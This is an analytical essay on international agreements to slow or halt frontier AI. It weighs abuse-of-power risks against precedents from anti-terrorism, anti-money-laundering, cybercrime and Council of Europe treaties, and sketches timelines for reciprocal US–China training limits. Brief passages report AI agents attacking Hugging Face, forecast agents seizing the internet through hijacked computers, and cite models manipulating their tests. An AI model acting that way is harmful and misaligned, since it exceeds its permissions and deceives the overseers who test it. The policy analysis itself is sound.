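Scher and colleagues admit that leaders could misuse the agreement's central AI facilities, its monitoring of training runs and its tracking of researchers. They accept this danger because they expect a greater one without an agreement. A superintelligence that reliably followed instructions could give whoever built it unrivalled economic, military or technological power. They think a private company would probably build it with little public oversight, perhaps leaving one to ten people in control. Halting development would give governments time to create better institutions first.

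Scher and colleagues note that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants, controls exports and restricts the publication of some nuclear research. They say multilateral control, narrow legal authority and transparency could reduce the risk of abuse where the agreement expanded the government's powers. The precedents show that a democracy can survive such powers, but they don't show that officials won't abuse them. Scher and colleagues also recommend domestic safeguards in their argument for the agreement, but none of the draft's fifteen articles requires a country to give its courts or legislature access to what the inspectors find.

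There is good evidence for part of the argument about a race. Frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips, so few organisations can build it, and a company's executives can make many decisions without consulting the public. A small group therefore already has considerable influence. It is much less certain that one group could gain enough power to overcome every rival.

Whether an agreement's terms would concentrate power depends largely on how quickly AI could speed up its own development. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They also cite research showing that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability had been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a six-month lead reduces the computation needed by a factor of about 1.7, which a rival could make up for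 by using more chips. But MacAskill considers a scenario in which efficiency improves by a factor of 100,000 in a single year, a conjecture about what happens when AI does most AI research. A six-month lead would then reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 300, and a rival might never catch up. He thinks political leaders probably won't expect such rapid progress.

MIRI's warning about dictatorship is also in tension with another part of its argument. Scher and colleagues doubt that developers will learn to control superintelligence before they build it. If they are right, the winner of a race would probably lose control along with everyone else rather than rule as a dictator. The warning therefore applies mainly if their central fear turns out to be wrong. This does not weaken their case for avoiding extinction, but the easier readers think control will be, the more reason they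 have to worry about who wins.

The comparison also assumes that the agreement holds. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a small group seizing power is 20 percent in a race and 5 percent under a working agreement, but might rise to 30 percent if the agreement collapses after governments have located and gathered the chips. The agreement is then safer than the race only if its chance of collapsing is below 60 percent. The powers it would leave behind are therefore a greater concern if leaders are likely to abandon it soon.

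### Would inspections expose a secret project at home?

Supporters of an agreement can also argue that foreign inspectors would make domestic abuse harder. A president might hide an illegal training run from Congress, but a Chinese inspector at the data centre would have a strong reason to look for it.

A duty to report to international inspectors can bring secret work inside a democracy to light. In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state institute had enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier. It disclosed this while preparing a fuller declaration of its nuclear activities under stricter inspection rules that it had just accepted. The government said it had not authorised the experiments, and it chose to report them. A president who had ordered a secret AI project, however, would try to keep inspectors away.

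The MIRI draft could help a president concentrate power. Inspectors would need approval from both the United States and China to make a surprise visit to a suspected site, so either government could block a search of its own territory. Together, the two governments could also amend the agreement without any other member's consent. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it can act quickly and reflects who leads in AI. The draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies instead has a council of fifteen countries, which could order a search by majority vote. That would make a domestic cover-up harder, but would probably also make the United States and China less willing to join.

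A foreign government that found an illegal project might not tell the public. It could demand something in return for its silence, or two leaders could agree to ignore each other's projects. No AI agreement has yet tested whether mutual inspection would protect citizens from their own government, so the claim that it would remains mostly conjecture. An agreement's drafters could make the claim more plausible by requiring inspectors to send their findings to the inspected country's legislature at the same time as to any foreign government. This would seriously hinder a secret American project, but it would do much less in China, where the legislature does not act independently of the Communist Party.

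## Does building on national law prevent abuse of power?

An AI agreement could leave every licence, inspection and penalty to its members' own laws. Foreign officials would then have little power over a member's citizens. But every government, including those that jail their critics, would keep whatever powers its own law gave it. International rules on terrorism, money laundering and cybercrime already work through national law, and governments have abused all three sets of rules.

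### A worldwide order to pass anti-terrorism laws

On 28 September 2001, less than three weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373. The Council's fifteen members used Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets them bind every UN member. Scheppele (2010), in *The International Standardization of National Security Law*, explains that earlier Chapter VII resolutions had usually dealt with particular conflicts or countries, whereas this one made all states change their domestic law. They had to:

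- treat terrorism, and planning, supporting or financing it, as especially serious crimes
- freeze suspects' assets
- share information about suspects with other states
- tighten border controls and checks on asylum claims
- take "the necessary steps" to prevent terrorist acts

The order came from the top down, before many states had such laws. But states carried it out through their own statutes, police and banks, so the case is a test of whether national implementation alone protects people.

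Governments complied unusually well. All 192 UN members reported to the Council on what they had done. In 2003 its experts counted 30 states that had fully complied, 60 that were well on the way, 70 that were willing but needed help, and only 20 that resisted.

The resolution did not define terrorism, because governments had never agreed on a definition, so each country wrote its own. Russia's 2006 law called terrorism an "ideology of violence". Ethiopia's 2009 law, which allowed the death penalty, covered acts that merely risked harming property or public services, if the person was trying to coerce the government. Parliament passed the draft unchanged. In 2012 a court used the law to sentence Eskinder Nega, a journalist critical of the government, to 18 years in prison.

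In a later essay, *Global Patriot Act* (The American Prospect, 2011), Scheppele argues that the resolution strengthened executives at the expense of parliaments and courts. Indonesia and Romania first introduced the required measures by decree. Bulgaria's cabinet froze assets on the interior minister's proposal, without involving parliament or the courts. When courts in Peru and Colombia ruled parts of their countries' programmes unconstitutional, the Security Council asked the two governments how they would keep the programmes going.

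It is hard to say how much of the repression the resolution caused. President Hosni Mubarak put an anti-terrorism clause into Egypt's constitution in 2007, but he had already governed under emergency law since 1981. Some countries took old laws against subversion or communism and changed the word to "terrorism", according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *From a War on Terrorism to Global Security Law*. In these countries the resolution mostly gave governments a new justification for powers they already had. The evidence that the resolution shifted power is stronger where a minister used it to avoid a vote.

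In Britain, for example, the Treasury had frozen suspects' assets through orders that Parliament never voted on. In January 2010 the UK Supreme Court struck the orders down, ruling that such a severe interference with property needed an act of Parliament. Parliament restored the freezes within two weeks. The ruling made ministers seek Parliament's consent, but at first it did little for the people whose assets were frozen.

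Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was on an older Security Council blacklist of people linked to al-Qaida and the Taliban, which Scheppele treats as part of the same system. The EU automatically froze his assets. Kadi could not challenge the evidence because the Council generally didn't share it, even with the governments that carried out the freezes. In 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled that the EU's regulation violated his rights to property and a fair procedure. The court had no authority over the UN list, and the EU soon froze his assets again under a slightly revised rule. But in December 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such listings, partly in response to rulings like this one, and Kadi came off the list in 2012.

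Scheppele expected court rulings of this kind to fragment the global system, which was already poorly coordinated because the same act could be terrorism in one country and lawful protest in another. An AI treaty that required members to punish "dangerous AI activity" without defining it could fail in the same two ways. Governments could use the phrase against their critics, and they would struggle to help one another because their laws covered different things.

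### Charity rules used against critics

In 2001, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering body, adopted what is now Recommendation 8, which asked countries to stop terrorists from using non-profit organisations to raise or move money. FATF cannot legislate, but its grey list makes foreign banks more cautious about dealing with the countries on it.

For years the assessments encouraged governments to regulate charities too heavily. The Global NPO Coalition on FATF pointed out in *Global NPO Coalition Input for Mitigating Measures to Unintended Consequences* that assessors had no criteria for identifying over-regulation. Governments therefore risked losing marks mainly for supervising charities too lightly.

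*FATF's Recommendation 8*, a paper by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes how Nicaragua's government cracked down on charities and campaign groups while claiming to comply with FATF's standards. Nicaragua closed more than 5,000 organisations in the six years to August 2024. FATF had warned in 2022 that the country might be misapplying its standards, but still took it off the grey list that October. In December 2020, Turkey's parliament passed a law that the government presented as a measure against financing weapons of mass destruction. The law also let the interior minister suspend non-profit officials facing terrorism charges.

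Governments have also abused FATF's other recommendations. For RUSI's *Suppression Laundering*, researchers collected 126 targets of deliberate abuse in 34 countries between 2013 and 2023. Half were not non-profit organisations but individual activists, journalists, media companies, opposition politicians and a few business people. Governments used three main methods:

- They froze bank accounts on mere suspicion, and courts then failed to set a date for the appeal.
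- They brought weak charges of money laundering or terrorist financing so that they could hold someone in custody before trial.
- They used the financial intelligence unit, the agency that collects reports from banks, to search through a critic's accounts.

Most cases came from authoritarian or partly democratic countries, but a few came from democracies. The researchers were looking for abuse, so their cases show how governments abuse the rules but not how often. The third method is the most relevant to AI. FATF requires these units to be independent, but police and prosecutors in some countries gave them orders anyway. An AI regulator that received companies' logs of suspicious users would hold similar information and could face the same pressure.

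FATF began a review of these "unintended consequences" in 2021. In 2023 it revised Recommendation 8 for the second time, to require measures that are targeted and proportionate to the risk. According to the Council of Europe's *Mitigating the unintended consequences of the FATF Standards*, a further procedure introduced in 2025 lets countries, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank raise concerns when a government's misuse of the standards disrupts legitimate non-profit work. (The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU.) A charity that its government has shut down cannot start the procedure itself, though non-profits can send information to assessors when their country is evaluated.

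These changes should help where officials misunderstood the standard or applied it too cautiously. But Just Security's *Rethinking Risk* doubts that they will stop governments that misuse the standard on purpose. A minister who closes a newspaper's bank account to silence it already knows that the measure is disproportionate. RUSI therefore proposes that assessors treat abuse as a failure to comply, which could count towards a place on the grey list. A government would then face consequences abroad for abuse, even if its own courts did nothing.

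### Two cybercrime treaties

The Budapest Convention of 2001 and the UN Convention against Cybercrime both require members to outlaw certain computer-related acts, give police the power to collect electronic evidence, and help with one another's investigations. Both leave most of the limits on that power to national law.

| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention against Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Council of Europe members, with Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States | A Russian initiative, negotiated among UN members and adopted in December 2024 |
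| Safeguards on police powers | National law must protect human rights, including those in the European Convention on Human Rights where it applies, and keep powers proportionate | National law must protect rights under each state's own international obligations, and keep powers proportionate |
| General rights clause | Only in the preamble | Nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of rights such as free expression and peaceful assembly |
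| Shared evidence | For any crime with electronic evidence | For the treaty's own crimes, and others with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Grounds for refusing to help | Political offences; harm to security or other essential interests | Likely persecution for political opinions, among others; harm to security or other essential interests |
| Who can join | The states that negotiated it, and others by unanimous invitation | Any state |
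| Members | About 80 parties in 2025 | More than 60 signatories in October 2025; far short of the 40 ratifications it needed in early 2026 |

The UN text is in some ways more protective than the Budapest Convention. In August 2024, states rejected Iran's proposal to delete its general rights clause by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. The four-year threshold also excludes some minor offences for which Budapest members can ask for help.

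But human rights groups, including Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argue that the UN convention will legitimise surveillance by repressive governments. It requires members to have powers such as real-time interception, while the strength of the safeguards depends on each member's law and the human rights treaties it has accepted. China signed the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but never ratified it. National law also determines which crimes meet the four-year threshold. Thailand punishes insults to the monarchy with three to fifteen years in prison, so these could count as serious crimes. A democratic government could refuse to hand over a suspect's messages, but another government that jails its critics might agree to.

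The original Budapest members had more in common. Most had accepted the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights, and the four non-European countries that helped negotiate the treaty had their own independent courts. This became less true as membership grew. Tunisia joined in 2024, two years after President Kais Saied issued a cybercrime decree that punishes "false news" with up to five years in prison. He had already dissolved parliament, so no legislature voted on the decree.

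Courts in the Philippines have provided only partial protection against abuse of the country's cybercrime law. The 2012 law drew on the Budapest Convention but added online libel, which the convention does not require. In 2014 the Supreme Court struck down a power to collect data about people's communications in real time without a warrant, but it upheld the libel offence for the original author of a post. A Manila court convicted the journalist Maria Ressa of online libel in 2020, the year before she won the Nobel Peace Prize.

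### What an AI treaty might endorse

If an international body certified China's system for regulating AI, it could appear to approve of the political censorship in the country's security assessments. Other governments might then copy those assessments and call them an accepted standard. China's government could tell its public that the world had reviewed its AI law and found it adequate.

Vague duties to cooperate would be worse. Suppose a treaty required members to report "serious violations of national AI law" to one another and to help investigate them. If a Chinese dissident living in Europe used a model to write political material banned in China and sent it to readers there, the Chinese government could ask a European regulator for the dissident's account details.

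A treaty can avoid this by recognising particular duties instead of whole legal systems. It could, for instance, cover the security of model weights and unauthorised access by AI agents, but exclude offences that consist only of speech. Incident reports could describe what the model did without naming its users. These limits would still let China and the United States exchange warnings, without requiring either to approve of the other's laws.

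### The Council of Europe's AI convention

A treaty could also admit only countries that accept human rights and democracy as conditions of joining. The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024, and legal scholars describe it as the first binding international treaty on AI.

Under the Council of Europe's text (2024), members must ensure that AI is used consistently with human rights and take measures that seek to stop it from undermining the separation of powers and judicial independence. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects should have enough information to contest its decisions, and a way to complain. Governments must assess risks, test systems where appropriate, and consider banning uses incompatible with rights or democracy.

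These duties apply in full to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each member can either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". Norway and the EU chose to apply the duties, which the EU does through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures.

The convention relies unusually heavily on national law. Its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) states that it creates no new human rights obligations. Countries may meet its duties with existing laws, and even with non-binding administrative guidance. A country with strong rights law therefore may not need to change much, while a country with weak law could claim that a ministry circular was enough.

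No international court or inspectorate would enforce the convention. Members would report within two years of joining and then periodically, and a conference of members could discuss the reports and make recommendations. The conference could also restrict the participation of a country that the Council of Europe had expelled for seriously violating its principles, as it expelled Russia in 2022.

National security is the largest gap. Members need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence. According to Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), the security exemption depends on an activity's purpose, not on who carries it out, so a private contractor could benefit from it. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted by SecurityWeek,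 said the convention's many caveats raised serious questions about whether anyone could enforce it.

The exemption still requires security activities to respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. If a security agency in a Council of Europe country used AI to choose which opposition activists to watch, an activist could complain to the European Court of Human Rights. The court ruled in 2021 that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy. But that protection would come from the older human rights convention. ECNL (2023), Fanucci's organisation, warned during the negotiations that countries outside the European human rights system were likely to join, and their citizens would not have this protection.

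The AI convention was not yet in force on 23 October 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories at that date, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU. Signatories already have a duty under the Vienna Convention not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis, suggests that governments may be slow to ratify because parliaments and ministries must first check and approve the text, and because the conference of members might gradually turn its broad principles into firmer expectations. Until the convention takes effect, governments that have signed get credit for supporting human rights without having to report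 on what they do.

The convention would also leave out many countries. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate it, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* points out that none was from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or mainland East Asia. Once the convention is in force, a country that did not help negotiate it can join only if every existing party agrees, according to a note from the Council of Europe (2025). This rule could keep out governments that would use membership to legitimise repression. It also makes the convention an unlikely route to an agreement with China.

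### Where the protection came from

Resolution 1373 is the closest thing to a test of whether national law prevents abuse, because it gave every country the same instructions. All of them had national laws, but people were safer from abuse in some countries than in others. In Britain and the EU, independent courts could strike down asset freezes that lacked parliamentary approval or a fair procedure. In Ethiopia, the government used the anti-terrorism law itself to repress people. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of courts, because countries with independent courts usually also have a free press and competitive elections. But it is strong evidence that national law does not protect people simply by being national.

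Legislative consent gave limited protection against abuse. It gives opponents a public debate and a chance to change the text, which Tunisians did not have with Saied's decree. But Ethiopia's parliament passed a repressive law unchanged, Turkey's gave the interior minister new powers over charities, and Britain's quickly restored asset freezes that a court had struck down. A leader who controls the majority can usually get its consent. Written rights also offer limited protection, because some national courts may be unable to enforce the rights promised in the UN cybercrime convention.

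The strongest protection in these cases came from courts that could rule against the government, especially when they had rights they could enforce. An AI treaty can't create such courts, but it can avoid giving governments an excuse to bypass them. Its drafters could state that the treaty gives officials no powers beyond those in national law, and that a court's refusal to enforce a measure on human rights grounds is not a breach. They could also let members stop sharing information with a government that uses it against critics. In countries without independent courts, withholding information this way would protect people more than another promise to respect their rights.

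## Can an urgent agreement wait for national law?

Courts and legislatures protect people partly by slowing governments down, but some people who build AI, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubt there is time for that. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

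### The case for dealing first

Amodei writes that in only four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. More recently, in November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). This finding covers only one company and doesn't measure how dangerous the resulting models are.

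AI laws have taken much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later. The first draft contained no special duties for such models. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced, but it followed a bill that the same senator had introduced in February 2024 and the governor had vetoed. Counting both bills, the effort took almost two years. At the pace METR measured, AI would develop as much in two years as it used to in four.

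Legislatures can pass laws quickly when their members agree. The Patriot Act, which widened American surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks. So the delay in AI law comes partly from disagreement, which a summit doesn't remove.

A country that regulates alone may also fear losing its lead. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) points out that Beijing would likewise have every reason to defect if it restrained Chinese developers while believing that American ones were secretly continuing their work.

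The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft agreement to halt superintelligence, adds that partial restraint can make things worse, because the cautious countries slow down while the reckless ones race ahead. Companies outside the agreement could also undercut those inside it, and the undercut companies would then lobby their governments to stay out.

How much a country loses by regulating first depends on what it requires. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, about a quarter of the six-month American lead that Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025. A duty to report incidents would take some staff time but hardly reduce a company's lead. Fear of losing the race is therefore a serious argument against a national cap on training, but a weak one against the reporting and testing laws that such a cap would later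 need.

Negotiating an agreement before passing a national law also saves less time than it seems to. Suppose the negotiation takes six months and the law takes eleven. If lawmakers start only after leaders finish negotiating, companies have no legal duty for seventeen months. The wait is just as long if the law comes first, but it falls to eleven months if both processes run at the same time.

### Where the proposals start

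In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI to improve more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. These are one executive's forecasts, and nobody can test them in advance.

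His plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

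The first step needs new law only to include unwilling companies, because evaluators can enter a willing company under a contract. The second step needs government help early, because rivals who agree to slow down may break competition law. The third step needs national law before any limit can bind companies.

Giving evaluators access has already proved hard. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies are doing useful things but not granting the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to hide.

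By the end of November, Amodei had made national law his first priority. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined American legislation with five elements, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in some detail. Frontier companies would have to assess risks before training a new model or using it internally, submit to outside tests and admit evaluators. For 60 to 90 days, they could not use a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, for which Amodei proposed no figures, and regulators could block a model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety.

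Anthropic adopted a waiting period of only 14 days for its own models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The gap illustrates the first-mover problem, in which a company acting alone gives up less than it would if every competitor had to do the same. Amodei has a commercial interest in rules that bind Anthropic's rivals. He also wants to keep restricting chip exports to China, which makes his third step harder. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called his plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

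More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which urges the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Center for American Progress notes that the letter doesn't specify how to do this. A government could support such an effort immediately without a statute, but it would need one to carry out most forms of pacing.

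Scher and colleagues describe how governments might build up to MIRI's full halt. They call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. First the American and Chinese leaders would make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next the two governments would exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and notify each other before major training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways of checking them before putting the formal agreement into effect. The last two stages are preparing for superintelligence and, eventually, building it safely.

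National law matters from the second stage, because a government can't give notice of a training run that no company has told it about. But most of the measures Scher and colleagues recommend for governments now are executive, including private information-sharing between companies and key officials, and possibly a White House-led organisation to centralise AI strategy. These would be quick but would leave Congress knowing less than the president from the start.

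Wagman, who used to chair the FATF's Risk Group, would have the two governments negotiate when to slow AI development instead of how fast it should go. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research on its own, or models getting better at manipulating their tests. When those signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than the safeguards, specified development steps would slow or pause. She accepts that verification can't be perfect and wants cheating to be detectable and to have serious enough consequences that both sides prefer to comply.

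Her proposal needs national law to be in place before any warning sign appears. The signs would show up in companies' internal figures, so a regulator must be able to demand those figures. The power to order a pause must also already exist, or legislators would start debating it just when development was supposed to stop. The law must also name who decides that a sign has appeared. If the president decides alone, he or she could use the emergency pause to halt a disfavoured company.

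Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would start with a federal law permanently banning superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The Democratic victories in November made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, but a ban would still have to get past the Senate filibuster and a president who has refused to slow AI down.

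### Agreements that are quick but still need consent

Lawmakers could remove much of the cost of moving first by passing a law that takes effect only when a rival enacts its equivalent:

1. Congress passes a limit on training and lists what a Chinese law must contain to match it, such as the same threshold, a serious penalty and access for inspectors.
2. China adopts a rule with a matching condition.
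3. An agency named in the American law compares the two texts and publishes its reasons.
4. Both limits start on the same day. If one country repeals its limit, the other's lapses too.

The United States used reciprocity in 1984, when Congress protected the layouts of computer chips from copying. Foreign designers generally got this protection only if their own country offered something similar. Japan passed its own law the next year, and the European Community adopted a directive in 1986. But a limit on AI would require both sides to give something up, while the chip law offered foreign chipmakers a benefit.

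A dormant law would answer Bessent's objection, since American companies would not have to pause before Chinese ones. It would only partly satisfy China. According to the Center for American Progress, China's state broadcaster said before the September talks the United States must first prove its rules work against its own companies. The United States could meet that demand by applying reporting and audit duties immediately and leaving only the limit on training dormant.

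Leaders who want to act sooner could sign an interim deal that lapses unless the legislature approves it. They would publish the text with its end date and send both to lawmakers the same day. Until the vote, each government could do only what existing law allowed. The Vienna Convention lets states apply a treaty provisionally while they wait to ratify it. To stop opponents from letting the deal lapse without a vote, Congress could borrow a procedure it has used for trade agreements, which guarantees a vote by a deadline and rules out filibusters and amendments. Without amendments, though, lawmakers couldn't fix a bad clause.

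Under a framework treaty, legislatures first approve general duties and a procedure for adding detail, and governments negotiate the detail later in protocols. The 1985 ozone convention contained no binding cuts, but the Montreal Protocol added them thirty months later. Controlling a new group of chemicals under the protocol requires an amendment that countries ratify individually, such as the Kigali Amendment. For chemicals already on the list, the parties can deepen the cuts by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus, and the change binds every member without another ratification.

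An AI treaty could let its members lower a computing threshold without ratifying the change, but require ratification for anything new, such as limits on research. Skipping ratification would help the treaty keep up with technology, but it could impose duties on companies that no legislature had voted for. In a similar case in 2006, a US appeals court held that a later decision by the Montreal Protocol's members, on exemptions for a pesticide, was not law that American courts could enforce. Framework treaties can also stall, as happened when the United States joined the climate convention but did not ratify the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets.

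Congress can also give its consent in advance and set conditions. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act does this for agreements under which American companies export reactors and nuclear fuel:

1. The law lists nine criteria. For example, the partner must promise not to use the material for weapons.
2. The president negotiates an agreement and sends Congress the text with an assessment of whether it could help spread nuclear weapons.
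3. Congress has 30 days in session for consultation and another 60 for review.
4. If the agreement meets the criteria, it takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it. If the president wants to waive one of them, Congress must vote in favour.

Congress used this process to put conditions on a 1985 agreement with China. American companies could not export reactors under the agreement until President Clinton certified in 1998 that China had met the conditions. But the president can veto a resolution against an agreement, so opponents may need two-thirds of both houses to block it. A similar law for AI would better secure legislators' consent if it required a vote in favour of every agreement limiting companies and let only routine agreements, such as those on sharing incident reports, take effect by default.

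### From a leaders' deal to the first inspection

Suppose the American and Chinese leaders agree to stop training runs above 10^27 FLOP, about three times the size of the run described earlier. They combine an interim deal with reciprocal laws. The dates below are guesses and assume that officials in both countries work quickly.

| Day | What happens | What makes it binding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The leaders publish the text. It lapses on day 270 unless both national laws are in force | Nothing; it is a political commitment |
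| 10 | Each government orders its own agencies to stop such runs and asks companies to declare their largest sites | Executive orders for agencies; companies comply voluntarily |
| 30 | The president sends Congress the agreement and a bill; Chinese ministries publish a draft rule | Nothing new |
| 120 | China adopts its rule, which stays dormant | Chinese law, once the American law matches |
| 210 | Congress passes the bill and approves the agreement, and the president signs | US law, once the named agency confirms the match |
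| 220 | The governments exchange notices, and both limits take effect | National law in both countries, and a binding agreement between them |
| 235 | American inspectors enter a declared Chinese site, and Chinese inspectors enter an American one | The access provisions in both laws |

Congress would have 180 days, four times as long as it spent on the Patriot Act but about half as long as California spent on its second bill. If Congress had already passed a standing law like section 123, the president could submit the agreement on day 0, and the review would end after 90 days in session.

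The inspection dates are easier to defend. Scher and colleagues want governments to start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Reaching the smallest covered clusters would take two years. The plan has to cover small clusters because its limit is 10^24 FLOP, which 100 chips can reach in about four months. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in the same time would take 100,000 chips, and 10,000 chips would need more than three years. If the limit were 10^27, inspectors could therefore start with the largest sites, which are also the easiest to find by satellite.

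A high limit makes quick inspection possible, but it leaves many dangerous models legal. Companies could also split a training run between several sites. As training methods improved, the two governments would probably have to lower the limit within a year or two.

The most dangerous gap is the seven months before day 220, when a company with 100,000 chips could finish one run above the limit and most of a second. Voluntary restraint might hold if there are few such companies and both governments watch them closely. But a company that doubts Congress will act would have a reason to start early.

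### If one legislature refuses

If Congress rejects the bill on day 210, or 41 senators block a vote, China's rule never takes effect and the interim deal lapses on day 270. No country then has to observe a limit alone, which is the main advantage of making the laws reciprocal.

Some of the damage would remain. Each government would know more about the other's largest data centres than it did on day 0. Companies that had waited would rush to make up the nine months, and might spend less on safety. China would also have learned that an American president can't deliver on such a promise, and would ask for more next time.

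China's legislature is much less likely to refuse a deal its leaders have made. The deal is more likely to fail there after day 220, if Beijing keeps the rule on the books but stops enforcing it. The first inspections are an early test of enforcement. The American law should therefore let the limit lapse if China repeals its rule or if an independent body finds a serious breach.

The end date also weakens the incentive to comply. In the repeated-game example, states kept the deal because they had future benefits to lose, and those benefits shrink as day 270 approaches. If either side expects the vote to fail, it may start preparing on day 200 for a large run. An earlier vote would help more than a later expiry date.

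### How an interim measure becomes permanent

Governments can also keep an arrangement going after it was supposed to end. The world's main trade agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, began to operate provisionally in January 1948, while countries prepared to join a permanent trade organisation. President Truman gave up trying to get that organisation through Congress in 1950. The provisional agreement was meant to be short-lived, but it lasted 47 years, until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Its long life was not an abuse in itself, because it helped to lower tariffs and Congress passed laws that authorised many of the American cuts.

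Expiry dates in national law don't guarantee that powers will end either. Sixteen of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions were due to end in 2005. Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006 and extended the other two, including the one that the National Security Agency used to collect phone records. The national emergency over Iran, which President Carter declared in 1979, lapses unless the president renews it each year, and presidents have done so for more than four decades.

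In the AI example, a president who lost the vote on day 210 could sign a second interim deal on day 269 with a slightly different title. He could ask companies to keep declaring their sites "voluntarily" while reminding them that they need export licences. By then officials would have a register of data centres, staff to maintain it and a foreign partner who wanted it to continue. An agreement to pause one class of training run could become a lasting system for supervising the whole industry, even though Congress had rejected it.

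The interim text could forbid renewal under any name unless each legislature votes for it. It could also require governments to delete the data they collected if the deal lapsed, although nobody could be sure that an intelligence agency had done so. For a real emergency, Congress could allow a single 30-day extension, with the reasons published on the first day. With a hard deadline, a useful limit might end because lawmakers were quarrelling over something else. A guaranteed vote well before day 270 would make that less likely without letting the president extend the deal alone.
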